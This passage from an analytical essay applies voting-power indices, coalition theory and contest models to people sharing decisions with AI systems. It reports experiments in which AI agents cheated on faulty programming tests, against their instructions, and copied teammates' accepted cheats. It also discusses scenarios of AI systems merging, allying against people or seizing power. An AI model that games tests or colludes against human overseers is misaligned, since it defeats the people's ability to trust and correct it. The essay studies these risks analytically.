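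Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent got none. Some of the difference presumably reflects agreement about who suits the job, but the 20 firms still behaved like a much smaller number of independent ones.

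Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on this for nine models from seven companies. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, in 1,000 cases, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Simulated panels of ten human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the models' number to 1.93, so counting each developer as a member would not make the members independent. The formula measures how much independent information the panel provides, not how many blocs it contains. The result is also too rough for a power index, which can change completely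 between two rival blocs and three.

Later studies with more or newer models found the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2 percent of questions. A statistical model that allowed for correlated errors predicted 2.3 percent, so correlations between pairs of models can understate how often they all fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

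Forecasts are closer to the judgments that voters make. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. If the votes of the three AI systems in the example were as correlated as these errors, at 0.77 on average, people would be pivotal 17 percent of the time instead of 75 percent. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, they would be pivotal 46 percent of the time.

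But votes may be less correlated than errors. The questions in these studies have right answers, whereas many votes are about whose interests should come first. Two copies of the same model, one acting for a landlord and the other for a tenant, might interpret the law identically and still vote on opposite sides. Similar reasoning is most likely to produce a bloc when the AI systems also share a goal, such as judging whether a new drug is safe.

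*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether AI agents pick up behaviour from each other. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

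Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same model. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round, and one planted agent always cheated. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent within three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share was 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

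These results are evidence against counting all copies of a model as one member. The copies behaved differently depending on what their neighbours had done, and after three rounds most were still not cheating. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models copy cheats most may depend on the setting.

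The experiments also give little sign of a shared aim. When the cheater recommended the cheat in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, and without the message 54 did. The agents seem to have copied a method that worked, or taken the acceptance of the cheat as permission. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Imitation like this could decide a single vote as effectively as an agreement, but a lasting bloc has to keep voting together from one proposal to the next.

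### Splitting, merging and copying

Members can sometimes change the list of members by merging or by splitting their votes between several identities. Computer scientists call such splitting false-name manipulation. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three members who have two votes each. When one of them splits into two members with one vote each, the effect on its total voting power depends on the quota.

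| Quota | Shapley–Shubik index before the split | Combined index after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In a body of n members, a member that splits in two can multiply its Shapley–Shubik index by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than two, and can divide it by at most (n + 1)/2. The last two rows reach these limits. Splitting in two can at most double a member's normalised Banzhaf index.

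These gains are real if each identity receives a share of a prize in proportion to its index, but they do not give the member more influence over the outcome. With a quota of six, the member could already block any proposal before the split, and its two identities together can do no more. The proof by Aziz and colleagues also implies that the unnormalised Banzhaf indices of the two identities always add up to the single member's index.

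Merging has similarly mixed effects. When six members have one vote each and the quota is five, a merger of two members raises their combined Shapley–Shubik index from 1/3 to 2/5 but lowers their combined normalised Banzhaf index from 1/3 to 5/17. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2013) proves that, in several cases, working out whether a split or merger would increase power can be extremely hard. This difficulty is weak protection against manipulation, because Aziz and colleagues show that the calculation is manageable when the weights are of moderate size.

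Splitting does change the outcome if votes are not proportional to holdings. In the square-root example from Zhang and colleagues, the holder of 600 coins regains influence by dividing them between two accounts. This raises its votes from 24.5 to 34.6, against 36.8 for the other four holders together. It then needs the support of any one other holder for a majority, even the smallest, who has 3.2 votes. With three accounts of 200 coins each, it would have 42.4 votes and be a dictator.

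Square-root voting therefore works only if someone can check who is behind each account. One vote per mind is even more vulnerable, because votes grow in proportion to the number of copies. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider AI systems that have a moral claim to equal treatment and could multiply as long as there was hardware to run them. Democratic principles would then entitle these minds to political control, including over welfare payments and property law. Suppose 1,000 people vote alongside 100 digital minds whose number doubles every month. People's share of the votes falls from 91 percent to 38 percent after four months and 1 percent after ten.

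One remedy Shulman and Bostrom suggest is to require anyone who makes copies of themselves to share a single vote with the copies. The digital minds in the example would then keep 9 percent of the votes, however many copies they made. Such a rule need not discriminate against AI systems, since people would probably adopt a similar one for themselves if they could make copies before an election. But the rule requires a definition of a copy. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or just another instance of the original, and the question gets harder once the two have spent a year apart.

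### Would advanced AI systems merge or ally?

Present AI systems cannot merge, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether later ones will. Some expect sufficiently advanced systems to coordinate so well that they act as a single agent, however many there are. Others object that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree and will probably grow gradually, at different rates in different systems. People would then notice AI influence becoming concentrated and could respond before it went too far. On this view, any handover of control would come while AI systems were only modestly better at coordinating than people are, and systems with different aims would still lose less through laws, trade and compromise than through conflict. Those who expect a single agent reply that gradual progress would not prevent AI systems from eventually acting as one.

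The voting examples only partly support the gradual view. When people have 40 votes and three AI systems have 20 each, people's influence falls steadily as the correlation between AI votes steadily rises. But mergers cause sudden drops. People's Banzhaf index falls from 3/4 to 1/2 when two of the AI systems merge, and to zero when the third joins them. The index stays at 1/2 until that last merger, so any warning of it would have to come from another source.

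AI systems could also remain separate and ally against people, but it is not obvious why they would choose each other as allies. A single system that sided with people could expose the others' plans, and people could reward it through contracts that courts enforce. A few people might be enough to make such an offer, and a system with modest wants might accept a small share of future resources. AI systems that intended to seize power illegally would find it harder to trust each other's promises.

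Those who expect an alliance among AI systems answer that people may fail to make credible offers even when it is in their interest, especially if the systems want a large share. Once the systems are capable enough, people might also be unable to judge one system's accusations against another. The systems might not need to trust each other if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power afterwards.

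One ally would not always be enough. If three AI systems split the remaining votes equally, people with 40 of the 100 votes need only one of them as an ally, but people with 20 need two.

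## Which coalitions form and who is left out

Members usually choose their coalition partners, but power indices treat coalitions as if they formed by chance. When a vote divides a prize, such as a fund or a set of offices, winners gain by keeping their coalition small, and a minority without a veto has no guaranteed place in it. Such a minority may still do well, because its payoff often depends less on how many votes it has than on how many partners it needs and whether a deal will hold afterwards.

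### Four theories of coalition choice

Suppose people have 40 of 100 votes, two AI blocs have 35 and 25, and any majority can divide a prize among its own members. This example and the other human–AI examples below assume that each bloc wants as much of the prize as it can get. Any two of the three blocs have a majority, so each bloc has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3.

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that winners avoid partners they don't need, since every extra partner wants a share and leaves one fewer loser to take from. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* gives his rule that participants form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". Riker derived it for contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss and members can pay each other for support. Some theorists doubted the derivation. Shepsle's *On the Size of Winning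 Coalitions* defended the principle against one of them, Robert Butterworth. If size means total votes, the smallest winning coalition in the example is the two AI blocs, with 60 votes, since a pair that includes people has 65 or 75. So under Riker's rule, people are left out and get nothing because they have the most votes.

The sociologist William Gamson reached the same result in 1961 with a different argument. He proposed that partners divide the prize in proportion to what each contributes, a rule now called Gamson's law. Each bloc then wants the smallest partner that gives it a majority. The AI bloc with 35 votes would get 58 percent of the prize (35/60) with the other AI bloc, but only 47 percent (35/75) with people. The AI bloc with 25 votes would get 42 percent with the other AI bloc and 38 percent with people, so the two AI blocs choose each other.

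John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed an index in 1978 that keeps the focus on small coalitions but drops the preference for partners who demand a small share. It assumes that only minimal winning coalitions form, that all of them are equally likely, and that their members divide the prize equally. In the example, each person belongs to two of the three possible pairs and gets half the prize in each, so each person's index is 1/3.

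The Deegan–Packel index can give a member with more votes a lower score than one with fewer. In [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], suppose people are the member with two votes and AI systems are the other four members. Of the five minimal winning coalitions, people belong to one with two members, where they get half, and one with four, where they get a quarter. Their index is (1/2 + 1/4)/5, or 15 percent, while each AI system with one vote has about 18 percent.

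David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled the bargaining itself in 1989. A random draw picks one member to propose a division, and the others vote on it. The game ends if a majority accepts, and otherwise there is another draw. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (Frechette, Kagel and Morelli, 2003) solves this game for three blocs, none of which has a majority. Each bloc can expect 1/3 of the total on average from a new draw, so it will accept an offer of 1/3 now. The proposer needs only one partner, so it gives that partner 1/3, keeps 2/3 and gives the other bloc nothing.

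The average payoff is 1/3 whatever the blocs' votes and even if some propose more often than others, because a bloc that seldom proposes gets more invitations. If people propose with a probability h equal to their share of the votes, and x is the probability that another bloc invites them, then

(2/3)h + (1/3)x = 1/3

so x = 1 − 2h. With 40 percent of the votes, people propose 40 percent of the time, receive an invitation 20 percent of the time and get nothing in the remaining 40 percent. With 25 percent of the votes, they get nothing only 25 percent of the time.

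The table compares people's payoffs under the four theories and shows what happens if people have 25 votes and the AI blocs have 40 and 35.

| Theory | People 40, AI blocs 35 and 25 | People 25, AI blocs 40 and 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Riker | 0 | A share that the size principle leaves open |
| Gamson | 0 | 42% |
| Deegan–Packel | 33% | 33% |
| Baron–Ferejohn, on average | 33% | 33% |

Under every theory in the table, people do no worse with fewer votes, and under two of them they do better. With 25 votes, they are the partner that needs the smallest share of the gains, so both AI blocs would rather form a coalition with them than with each other.

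### Stable divisions and vetoes

A division of the prize is stable if no winning coalition could break away and give all its members more. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core. In a simple voting game where a winning coalition can divide the prize as it likes, the core is empty unless there is a veto player.

To prove this, suppose nobody has a veto, and pick any member. The others can win without that member, so they will break away unless they already have the whole prize between them. In a stable division, that member must therefore get nothing. The same argument applies to every member, which is impossible if they have divided the whole prize. If there is a veto player, giving it everything is stable, because no coalition can win without it and it has nothing more to gain.

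In the example with 40, 35 and 25 votes, suppose people and the larger AI bloc agree to take half each. The smaller AI bloc would get nothing, so it offers the larger one 60 percent and keeps 40. People, now left out, can then offer the smaller bloc half. Whatever the current deal, some bloc can always improve its share by offering another bloc a better one.

If another bloc has a veto, a minority without one gets nothing in any stable division, however many votes it has. In [51; 50, 49, 1], for example, this happens to the bloc with 49 votes. If no bloc has a veto, the minority may get a good deal, but another bloc can always outbid it.

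Raising the quota changes this. With a quota of 61 in the example, people become the only bloc with a veto, and the only stable division gives them the whole prize. With a quota of 76, all three blocs have a veto and every division is stable. These results apply to prizes that the winners can divide freely. They don't imply that a body will keep reversing a yes-or-no decision, or that real negotiators will bargain forever.

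### Winners who can expel their partners

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) drops the assumption, made in the theories so far, that a deal is final. Members cannot make binding promises about what they will do later, so the winners can turn on each other. Each member has some strength, such as votes, money or weapons. Any group with more than half of the total strength can permanently expel the rest, and the survivors can then repeat the process. When the expulsions stop, the remaining members divide the prize in proportion to their strength.

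Under this rule no pair is safe unless its members are equally strong, because the stronger one can expel the weaker. If three members have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the members with 3 and 4 could expel the member with 5, as Riker's principle predicts. But the member with 3 can foresee that the member with 4 would then expel it, so it refuses to join. The same reasoning rules out the other pairs, and no member is strong enough to act alone. All three therefore stay, and they receive 25, 33 and 42 percent of the prize.

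If a fourth member with a strength of 10 joins, it is stronger than any two of the others combined. It would dominate any group of three that included it, so none of the others can safely side with it. The original three are safe with each other and have a combined strength of 12 against 10, so they expel the strongest member.

The strongest member is not always expelled. If four members have strengths of 2, 4, 7 and 10, those with 4, 7 and 10 can expel the weakest and form a safe group, because none of them outweighs the other two combined. The members with 2, 4 and 7 could instead expel the strongest, but the member with 7 would then outweigh the other two and expel them.

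These two bodies of four have the same winning coalitions. In both, the strongest member can win with any one partner, and the other three can win together. The Shapley–Shubik index is therefore 1/2 for the strongest and 1/6 for each of the others. Yet the strongest gets nothing in one body and nearly half the prize in the other, a difference that an index based only on the initial winning coalitions cannot show.

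In the first body, the member with a strength of 10 has 45 percent of the total strength and gets nothing, while the member with 3 has 14 percent and gets a quarter of the prize. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a member might even give up weapons to become an acceptable partner. The member with 10 would have to drop below 5, for instance to 4.5. The members with 3 and 4 would then prefer it to the member with 5, because a weaker partner leaves them a larger share.

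A member can also lose a safe position when someone new joins. If a member with strength 2 joins the original three, it can form a safe majority with the members with strengths 3 and 4. They expel the member with strength 5, who had the largest share of the prize before the newcomer arrived.

A stricter majority does not always protect the weak either. Suppose the members again have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, but expelling anyone now takes more than 60 percent of the strength. If only the members with 4 and 5 remain, the stronger has just 56 percent of their combined strength and can no longer expel the other. That makes them a safe pair, so they expel the member with 3. Raising the threshold further does not consistently help the weakest member. At 65 percent, the members with 3 and 5 are also a safe pair, and the member with 5 prefers the weaker partner, so they expel the member with 4. At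 70 percent, those two are too weak to expel anyone, and the members with 4 and 5 again expel the member with 3. Once an expulsion takes more than 75 percent, the weakest member has a veto and all three stay.

The model fits a junta better than an assembly with protected seats. A court-enforced constitution can stop a majority from expelling anyone, and enforceable contracts can make promises credible. The danger to people sharing decisions with AI systems would be greatest if a temporary majority could change who votes or who owns the resources.

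### How coalition governments divide cabinet posts

Coalition governments provide much evidence on how winners divide a prize, because the parties must share out the ministries. In *Refining Gamson*, Martin and Vanberg (2026) analysed 910 parties in 308 governments across 16 parliamentary democracies. In a conventional regression on these data, parties' shares of the coalition's seats explain 89 percent of the variation in their shares of ministries. Small parties get somewhat more than their proportional share.

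Martin and Vanberg argue that this method is unsuitable for shares that must add up to one. Using an alternative, they find a weaker relationship, in which a party's ministries rise by about 3 percent when its seats rise by 4 percent relative to its partners'. By this estimate, a party that contributes 25 percent of the seats in a two-party government gets about 31 percent of the ministries. The relationship was significantly weaker than the conventional estimate in 148 of the 308 governments and significantly stronger in 17.

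Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts a bonus for the proposer, who in a parliamentary system is usually the leader of the prime minister's party. For decades researchers found no such bonus, but they studied the same 14 West European countries. Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025), in *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?*, added 476 coalition cabinets from other postwar democracies, 285 from Europe between the wars and 111 from Indian states. In all three new samples, the prime minister's party got a larger share of portfolios than its seats would predict. In those 14 West European countries, it got slightly less than its seats would predict, or about what they would predict when the comparison was within countries or cabinets.

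Both theories therefore have some support. Cox (2021), in *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law*, offers a reason for proportional sharing: negotiators have to include everyone who could deprive the coalition of its majority, which can include factions within a party as well as the party itself. On this account, a large human bloc might get more if its members could credibly threaten to leave the coalition.

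Studies of how governing parties divide cabinet posts are poor evidence about who gets left out, because they cover only parties already in government. Parties with more seats also tend to have more possible partners, which makes it hard to separate the effect of votes from the effect of bargaining position, but experimenters can change one without the other.

### Laboratory bargaining with unequal votes

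Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004), in *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, asked groups of three students to divide $30 by majority vote under Baron and Ferejohn's rules. In some sessions each student had 33 votes. In others, two students had 45 votes and one had 9, and the chance of proposing was proportional to votes. In both cases, any two students formed a majority. When a student with 45 votes proposed and chose the student with 9 as a partner, Gamson's law predicted that the proposer would keep 83 percent of the money, while Baron and Ferejohn's model predicted 67 percent.

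Proposers kept much less than either, taking an average of 52 percent in accepted offers with unequal votes and 49 to 55 percent with equal votes, depending on their experience. They had good reason to be generous, since students rejected at least 97 percent of offers below a third of the money. Inexperienced students also rejected about a quarter of the offers between $10 and $14.49, which they should accept according to the model.

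Experienced proposers with 45 votes offered money to the student with 9 votes 77 percent of the time and to the other student with 45 votes 47 percent of the time. Some offered money to both. When all three students were equally likely to propose, the figures were 61 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. This favours Baron and Ferejohn's explanation, in which a small bloc is attractive because it rarely proposes.

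The same researchers ran another experiment in which blocs with two, two and one votes took turns to demand part of $50. When the one-vote bloc was in a winning pair, it got about half. The researchers then divided each bloc's winnings by its number of votes, as if its members had to share them. This gave the two-vote blocs a fairness argument for taking twice as much, and at first they did get more, but the gap shrank with practice. A human bloc that asked for a larger share because it had more people to support might find that argument similarly weak.

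These results also cast doubt on some of the evidence for Gamson's law. Frechette and colleagues simulated 198 elections in which every player followed Baron and Ferejohn's model exactly, then ran the kind of regression that researchers run on cabinets. Votes appeared to increase payoffs because blocs with more votes proposed more often. The relationship is stronger in real cabinets than in the simulation, so how often blocs propose explains only part of it.

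Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005), in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, tested how vetoes and new members affect payoffs. In their experiment, 160 students in Nottingham played a total of 480 games in which they divided 120 points. Any player could propose a division at any time, and the first proposal to get enough votes took effect. The table compares average earnings in the last four of ten rounds with two predictions.

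| Game | Votes | Nucleolus | Shapley–Shubik | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5; 3, 2, 2] | 3 | 120 | 80 | 91.1 |
| | 2 | 0 | 20 | 14.4 |
| [4; 3, 2, 2] | 3 | 40 | 40 | 47.2 |
| | 2 | 40 | 40 | 36.4 |
| [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 3 | 40 | 50 | 68.9 |
| | 2 | 40 | 30 | 25.1 |
| | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.9 |

In [5; 3, 2, 2], the member with three votes has a veto, and the only division in the core gives it all 120 points. Its average share never reached 120, but it learned to ask for more, and its share in deals with one partner rose from 77 points in the first round to 98 in the last.

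The other two games have no veto player, so no division is stable (the core is empty). Every group still reached an agreement within two and a quarter minutes, but some members got nothing. Across all three games, the share of groups that formed a minimal winning coalition rose from 46 percent in the first round to 85 percent in the last, while the share that divided equally among all members fell from 35 to 4 percent.

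The game [4; 3, 2, 2] resembles the example in which people have 40 votes and two AI blocs have 35 and 25. The largest member earned slightly more than either of the others, although Riker's principle and Gamson's law both predict that the two smaller members will join and leave it with nothing.

The member with one vote in [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] did far worse than its Shapley–Shubik index of 1/12. It could win only with both of the members who had two votes, and they usually preferred a deal with the member who had three. That coalition formed in eight of 160 games, and in only one of the last 64. If people were in that position, the index would overstate their payoff about elevenfold.

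Adding it to [5; 3, 2, 2] still helped others. It ended the strongest member's veto, so the members with two votes could threaten to form a different coalition. They rarely had to do so, but they went from 14.4 points to 25.1. People could be useful to AI systems in the same way, as an alternative partner that strengthens someone else's bargaining position without receiving anything for it.

### Language models under majority rule and unanimity

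In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, bargain with one another. Each represented a group and was told to get the best payoff for it. The copies exchanged proposals, one made a final offer from a menu of eight plans, and all three voted. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted, and only one plan on the menu would make all three better off than the fallback. Ali ran each game twice under each voting rule, with different information about the earlier messages, which gave 24 final offers per rule. Under majority rule, 15 passed, each at one group's expense. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected each group from losses, but in the other 22 cases all three missed an available gain.

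An experiment with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, shows why. In all 60 games that required unanimity, the representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan asked for one that would benefit all three groups. In one game the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points, and this representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered 77, 33 and 71, and the representative whose group would have received 33 voted no. Another plan would have given the proposer 57 points and left every group better off than the fallback.

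Only six of the 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone. The number rose to 31 when the proposer was also shown how many groups would gain from each plan, even though the proposer could already see every payoff. The voters were more reliable than the proposer. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the threatened group's representative vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it. The veto let a group block a harmful plan but not propose a beneficial one, which matches Coleman's distinction between the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it.

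The study is small and artificial. Its comparison of voting rules is based on 12 conflict games, with one model in all three roles, known payoffs and a single final offer from a fixed menu. No people took part, and each representative was instructed to look after its own group. The results are evidence that language models can shut out a minority when they have those instructions and a majority vote is enough. They don't show that AI systems would choose to shut out people.

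### People as partners of divided AI systems

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer among several superintelligent AI systems than under one. If each system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single system would probably not share them, whereas about a tenth of a large population would. They add that even without such allies, people could have influence as part of a coalition, as small states do in international relations.

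With reliable AI allies, people could win a vote without holding a majority themselves. If a tenth of all AI votes always went with them, people would need just over 44.4 percent of the total. Below that, they would have to bargain with AI systems that had other aims. People could offer an AI bloc the decisive votes whenever the two together had a majority, as in the example with 40, 35 and 25 votes.

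That offer is worthless if people are a dummy player, as they are with 10 percent of the votes against three equal AI blocs. The experiment by Montero and colleagues suggests that it is also worth little when people need two partners who could each make a simpler deal elsewhere. Small states can also offer things besides votes, such as territory and trade, so the comparison holds only if people have something similar to offer.

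Disagreements among AI systems might create openings for people, but these may not last. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), older language models sorted themselves into working groups. With ordinary prompts, 42 percent of the trials ended in an arrangement that no agent wanted to leave, compared with 73 percent when the prompts guided agents through the choice of group. The trials did not involve voting or people, but they suggest that better reasoning could make coalitions of AI systems harder to break up.

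People can lose out even if no AI system is hostile to them. In Baron and Ferejohn's model, people with 40 percent of the votes get nothing in 40 percent of decisions because the proposer needs only one partner. Over many separate budgets they still average a third of the money, but not if losing once removes them from all later decisions. If the risk stayed at 40 percent each time, their chance of still being included after five decisions would be 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent.

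The case for people as useful partners is therefore strongest when decisions are repeated, a majority cannot change the rules, and people can complete a majority with one partner. It is much weaker when the decision is about the rules themselves, such as who may vote. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge a danger that no voting model includes. AI systems that fail to agree might fight, and people could be casualties even if neither side meant them harm.

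## When control of resources works like a vote

A share of resources works like a share of votes only in some settings. A few institutions convert money into votes by rule. Elsewhere, money, computing power and armed force may improve a side's chance of winning something that only one side can have, or they may buy goods in proportion to what each side spends. Suppose people hold 30 percent of all resources and a united AI side holds 70 percent. People have no influence in a simple majority vote, some chance of getting everything in a contest, and enough to buy 30 percent of what is for sale in a market. The human–AI figures here and below are worked examples that assume two united sides unless otherwise stated.

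### Votes, contests and divisible goods

The IMF uses each member country's financial subscription, which it confusingly calls a quota, both to set most of the country's votes and to divide assets among members. The most important decisions need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 percent, can block them alone, while a country with 14 percent could not. But when the IMF created $650 billion of reserve assets in 2021, it distributed them in proportion to subscriptions, so a country with 1 percent of subscriptions received 1 percent of the assets, whether or not its votes could ever change a decision.

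Company shares also have both roles, since dividends are proportional to holdings while votes, like those of blockchain tokens, count towards a majority. Abeltino and colleagues note that ownership chains widen the gap between a shareholder's claim on profits and their control. Someone who owns 51 percent of a company that owns 51 percent of another has a claim to only 26 percent of the second company's profits, but can control both companies.

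In a contest, no rule sets the amount needed to win. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, define contests as games in which each player exerts effort to raise its chance of winning a prize, and list lobbying, patent races, lawsuits, political campaigns and wars as examples. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, trace armed contests to imperfectly enforced property rights. Owners who cannot rely on enforcement must spend some of what they own on defending the rest.

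### Contest success functions

Economists describe such struggles with a contest success function, which converts the resources each side commits into its probability of winning. The most common version is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in work on lobbying. If one side commits x and the other y, the first side wins with probability

xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

The odds are therefore (x/y)ᵐ, where m measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. The table gives people's chance of winning when both sides commit all their resources.

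| Decisiveness m | People hold 10% | 30% | 40% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 4 | under 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

As m grows, the odds (x/y)ᵐ shrink towards zero if x is smaller than y and grow without limit if x is larger. In the limit, a side with 49 percent never wins and one with 51 percent always does, as in a simple majority vote between two blocs. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the classic Lanchester equations of military combat already have this all-or-nothing outcome. The equations also adjust for fighting effectiveness, which moves the threshold. If one unit of AI resources is worth two human units, for example, people need more than two thirds of the total to win.

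The contest no longer works like a vote when there are more than two sides. Each side's chance of winning is then its xᵐ divided by the sum for all sides. If people have 40 percent and two rival AI systems have 30 each, people win with probability 0.40 at m = 1, 0.47 at m = 2 and 0.61 at m = 4. As m grows, their chance approaches 1, because the largest side can win without a majority. In a vote with the same holdings, any two of the three sides form a majority, so people's Shapley–Shubik index is only 1/3. People's advantage in the contest depends on the AI systems fighting separately. If the two combine their resources, people's chance at m = 4 falls from 0.61 to 0.16.

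The value of m depends mostly on how much chance affects the outcome, and it is lower when chance matters more. Jia and colleagues describe models in which each side's performance depends on its effort and on chance, and the better performance wins. One of their examples is a race for a patent. If firms run 100 equally promising experiments between them and the best resulting idea wins the patent, a firm that runs 30 of them wins with probability 0.30, which is the ratio form with m = 1. If the government instead auctioned the patent and kept every bid, including the losing ones, the highest bidder would always win, which is the limit of large m. The prize is indivisible in both cases, so indivisibility alone does not create a threshold.

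Defenders often have an advantage that the basic formula leaves out. Garfinkel and Skaperdas multiply the defender's term by a constant φ and the attacker's by 1 − φ, so that a defender with equal arms wins with probability φ. With φ = 0.7, defenders with 30 percent of all resources would beat an attacker with the other 70 percent half the time at m = 1, 30 percent of the time at m = 2 and 7 percent at m = 4. Compared with the basic formula, the defensive advantage adds 20 percentage points to their chance of winning at m = 1 but only about four at m = 4.

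Hirshleifer's alternative to the ratio form makes the outcome depend on the difference between the two sides' resources:

1 / (1 + exp(k(y − x)))

Here k plays the role of m. With k = 0.04, a side with 30 units against 70 wins with probability 0.17. If both sides double their resources, that probability stays the same under the ratio form but falls to 0.04 under this one, because the gap has grown from 40 units to 80. If conflict works this way, people could keep 30 percent of a growing economy and still lose nearly all their chance of winning.

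Under the difference form, a side that commits nothing against 100 units still has about a 2 percent chance of winning, whereas under the ratio form it has none. Surrender can therefore make sense. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, again with k = 0.04, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 units, and the second commits nothing but keeps 6.7 percent of the prize. Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit battles on open ground with full information, and the difference form to fit conflicts where the loser has refuges and the winner tires.

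Nobody knows which form or exponent would describe a struggle between people and AI systems. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates for armed conflict. The figures here show how much the outcome depends on decisiveness, but they are not forecasts.

### Resources held and resources committed

A side rarely commits everything it owns to a conflict. Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyse a model in which each side divides its resources between arms and useful production, and the winner takes everything both sides have produced. Suppose people have 30 units, the AI side has 70, both are equally productive, and m = 1. Each side then spends 25 on arms, so people have an even chance of winning despite starting with less than half as much as the AI side.

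The richer side holds back because it produces most of the prize, and every unit it spends on arms shrinks the prize. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The next table extends the example to higher values of m, where people spend all 30 units on arms.

| Decisiveness m | People's chance if both sides commit everything | People's chance if each side chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
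| 2 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Better odds do not make people better off, because both sides spend resources on arms. At m = 1, they turn half of all resources into arms, and people can expect 25 units on average, compared with 30 if property were secure. At m = 4, they can expect about nine. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, in *The Paradox of Power*, similarly conclude that poorer contenders often improve their position by fighting harder, and that the richer side gains relative to them only when conflict is decisive enough.

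I would not rely on this paradox to protect people, because it assumes that both sides can produce arms equally well and that the richer side cares about the production it gives up. An AI side that made better weapons, or that could arm itself with little harm to its other goals, would have less reason to hold back.

### What brings a real system closer to one case

Some decisions cannot be divided in proportion to votes. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, 48 percent of voters chose to remain, but the country could not keep 48 percent of its membership. A minority would likewise be unable to get a proportional share of the outcome in a decision on whether to build a particular AI system or go to war.

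Other outcomes are indivisible only because a rule makes them so. In the US presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush led in Florida by 537 votes out of nearly six million and received all 25 of the state's electoral votes, though Florida could have divided them almost equally. Changing a rule like this can give a minority its share of the outcome without giving it more votes.

Secure property rights let a minority keep and spend its share of resources even after it loses a vote. In 1909 Britain's House of Lords, dominated by landowners, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The Parliament Act of 1911 ended the Lords' veto over money bills and reduced their veto over most other bills to the ability to delay them. The peers lost much of their power over legislation but kept their estates, minus any taxes the elected house imposed.

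Property is much less safe when the winners can take it. English monasteries were among the country's largest landowners in the 1530s, and their holdings had given them a large share of the land's produce for centuries. But they had little force to defend those holdings, and by 1540 Henry VIII's government had closed all the monasteries and taken their land.

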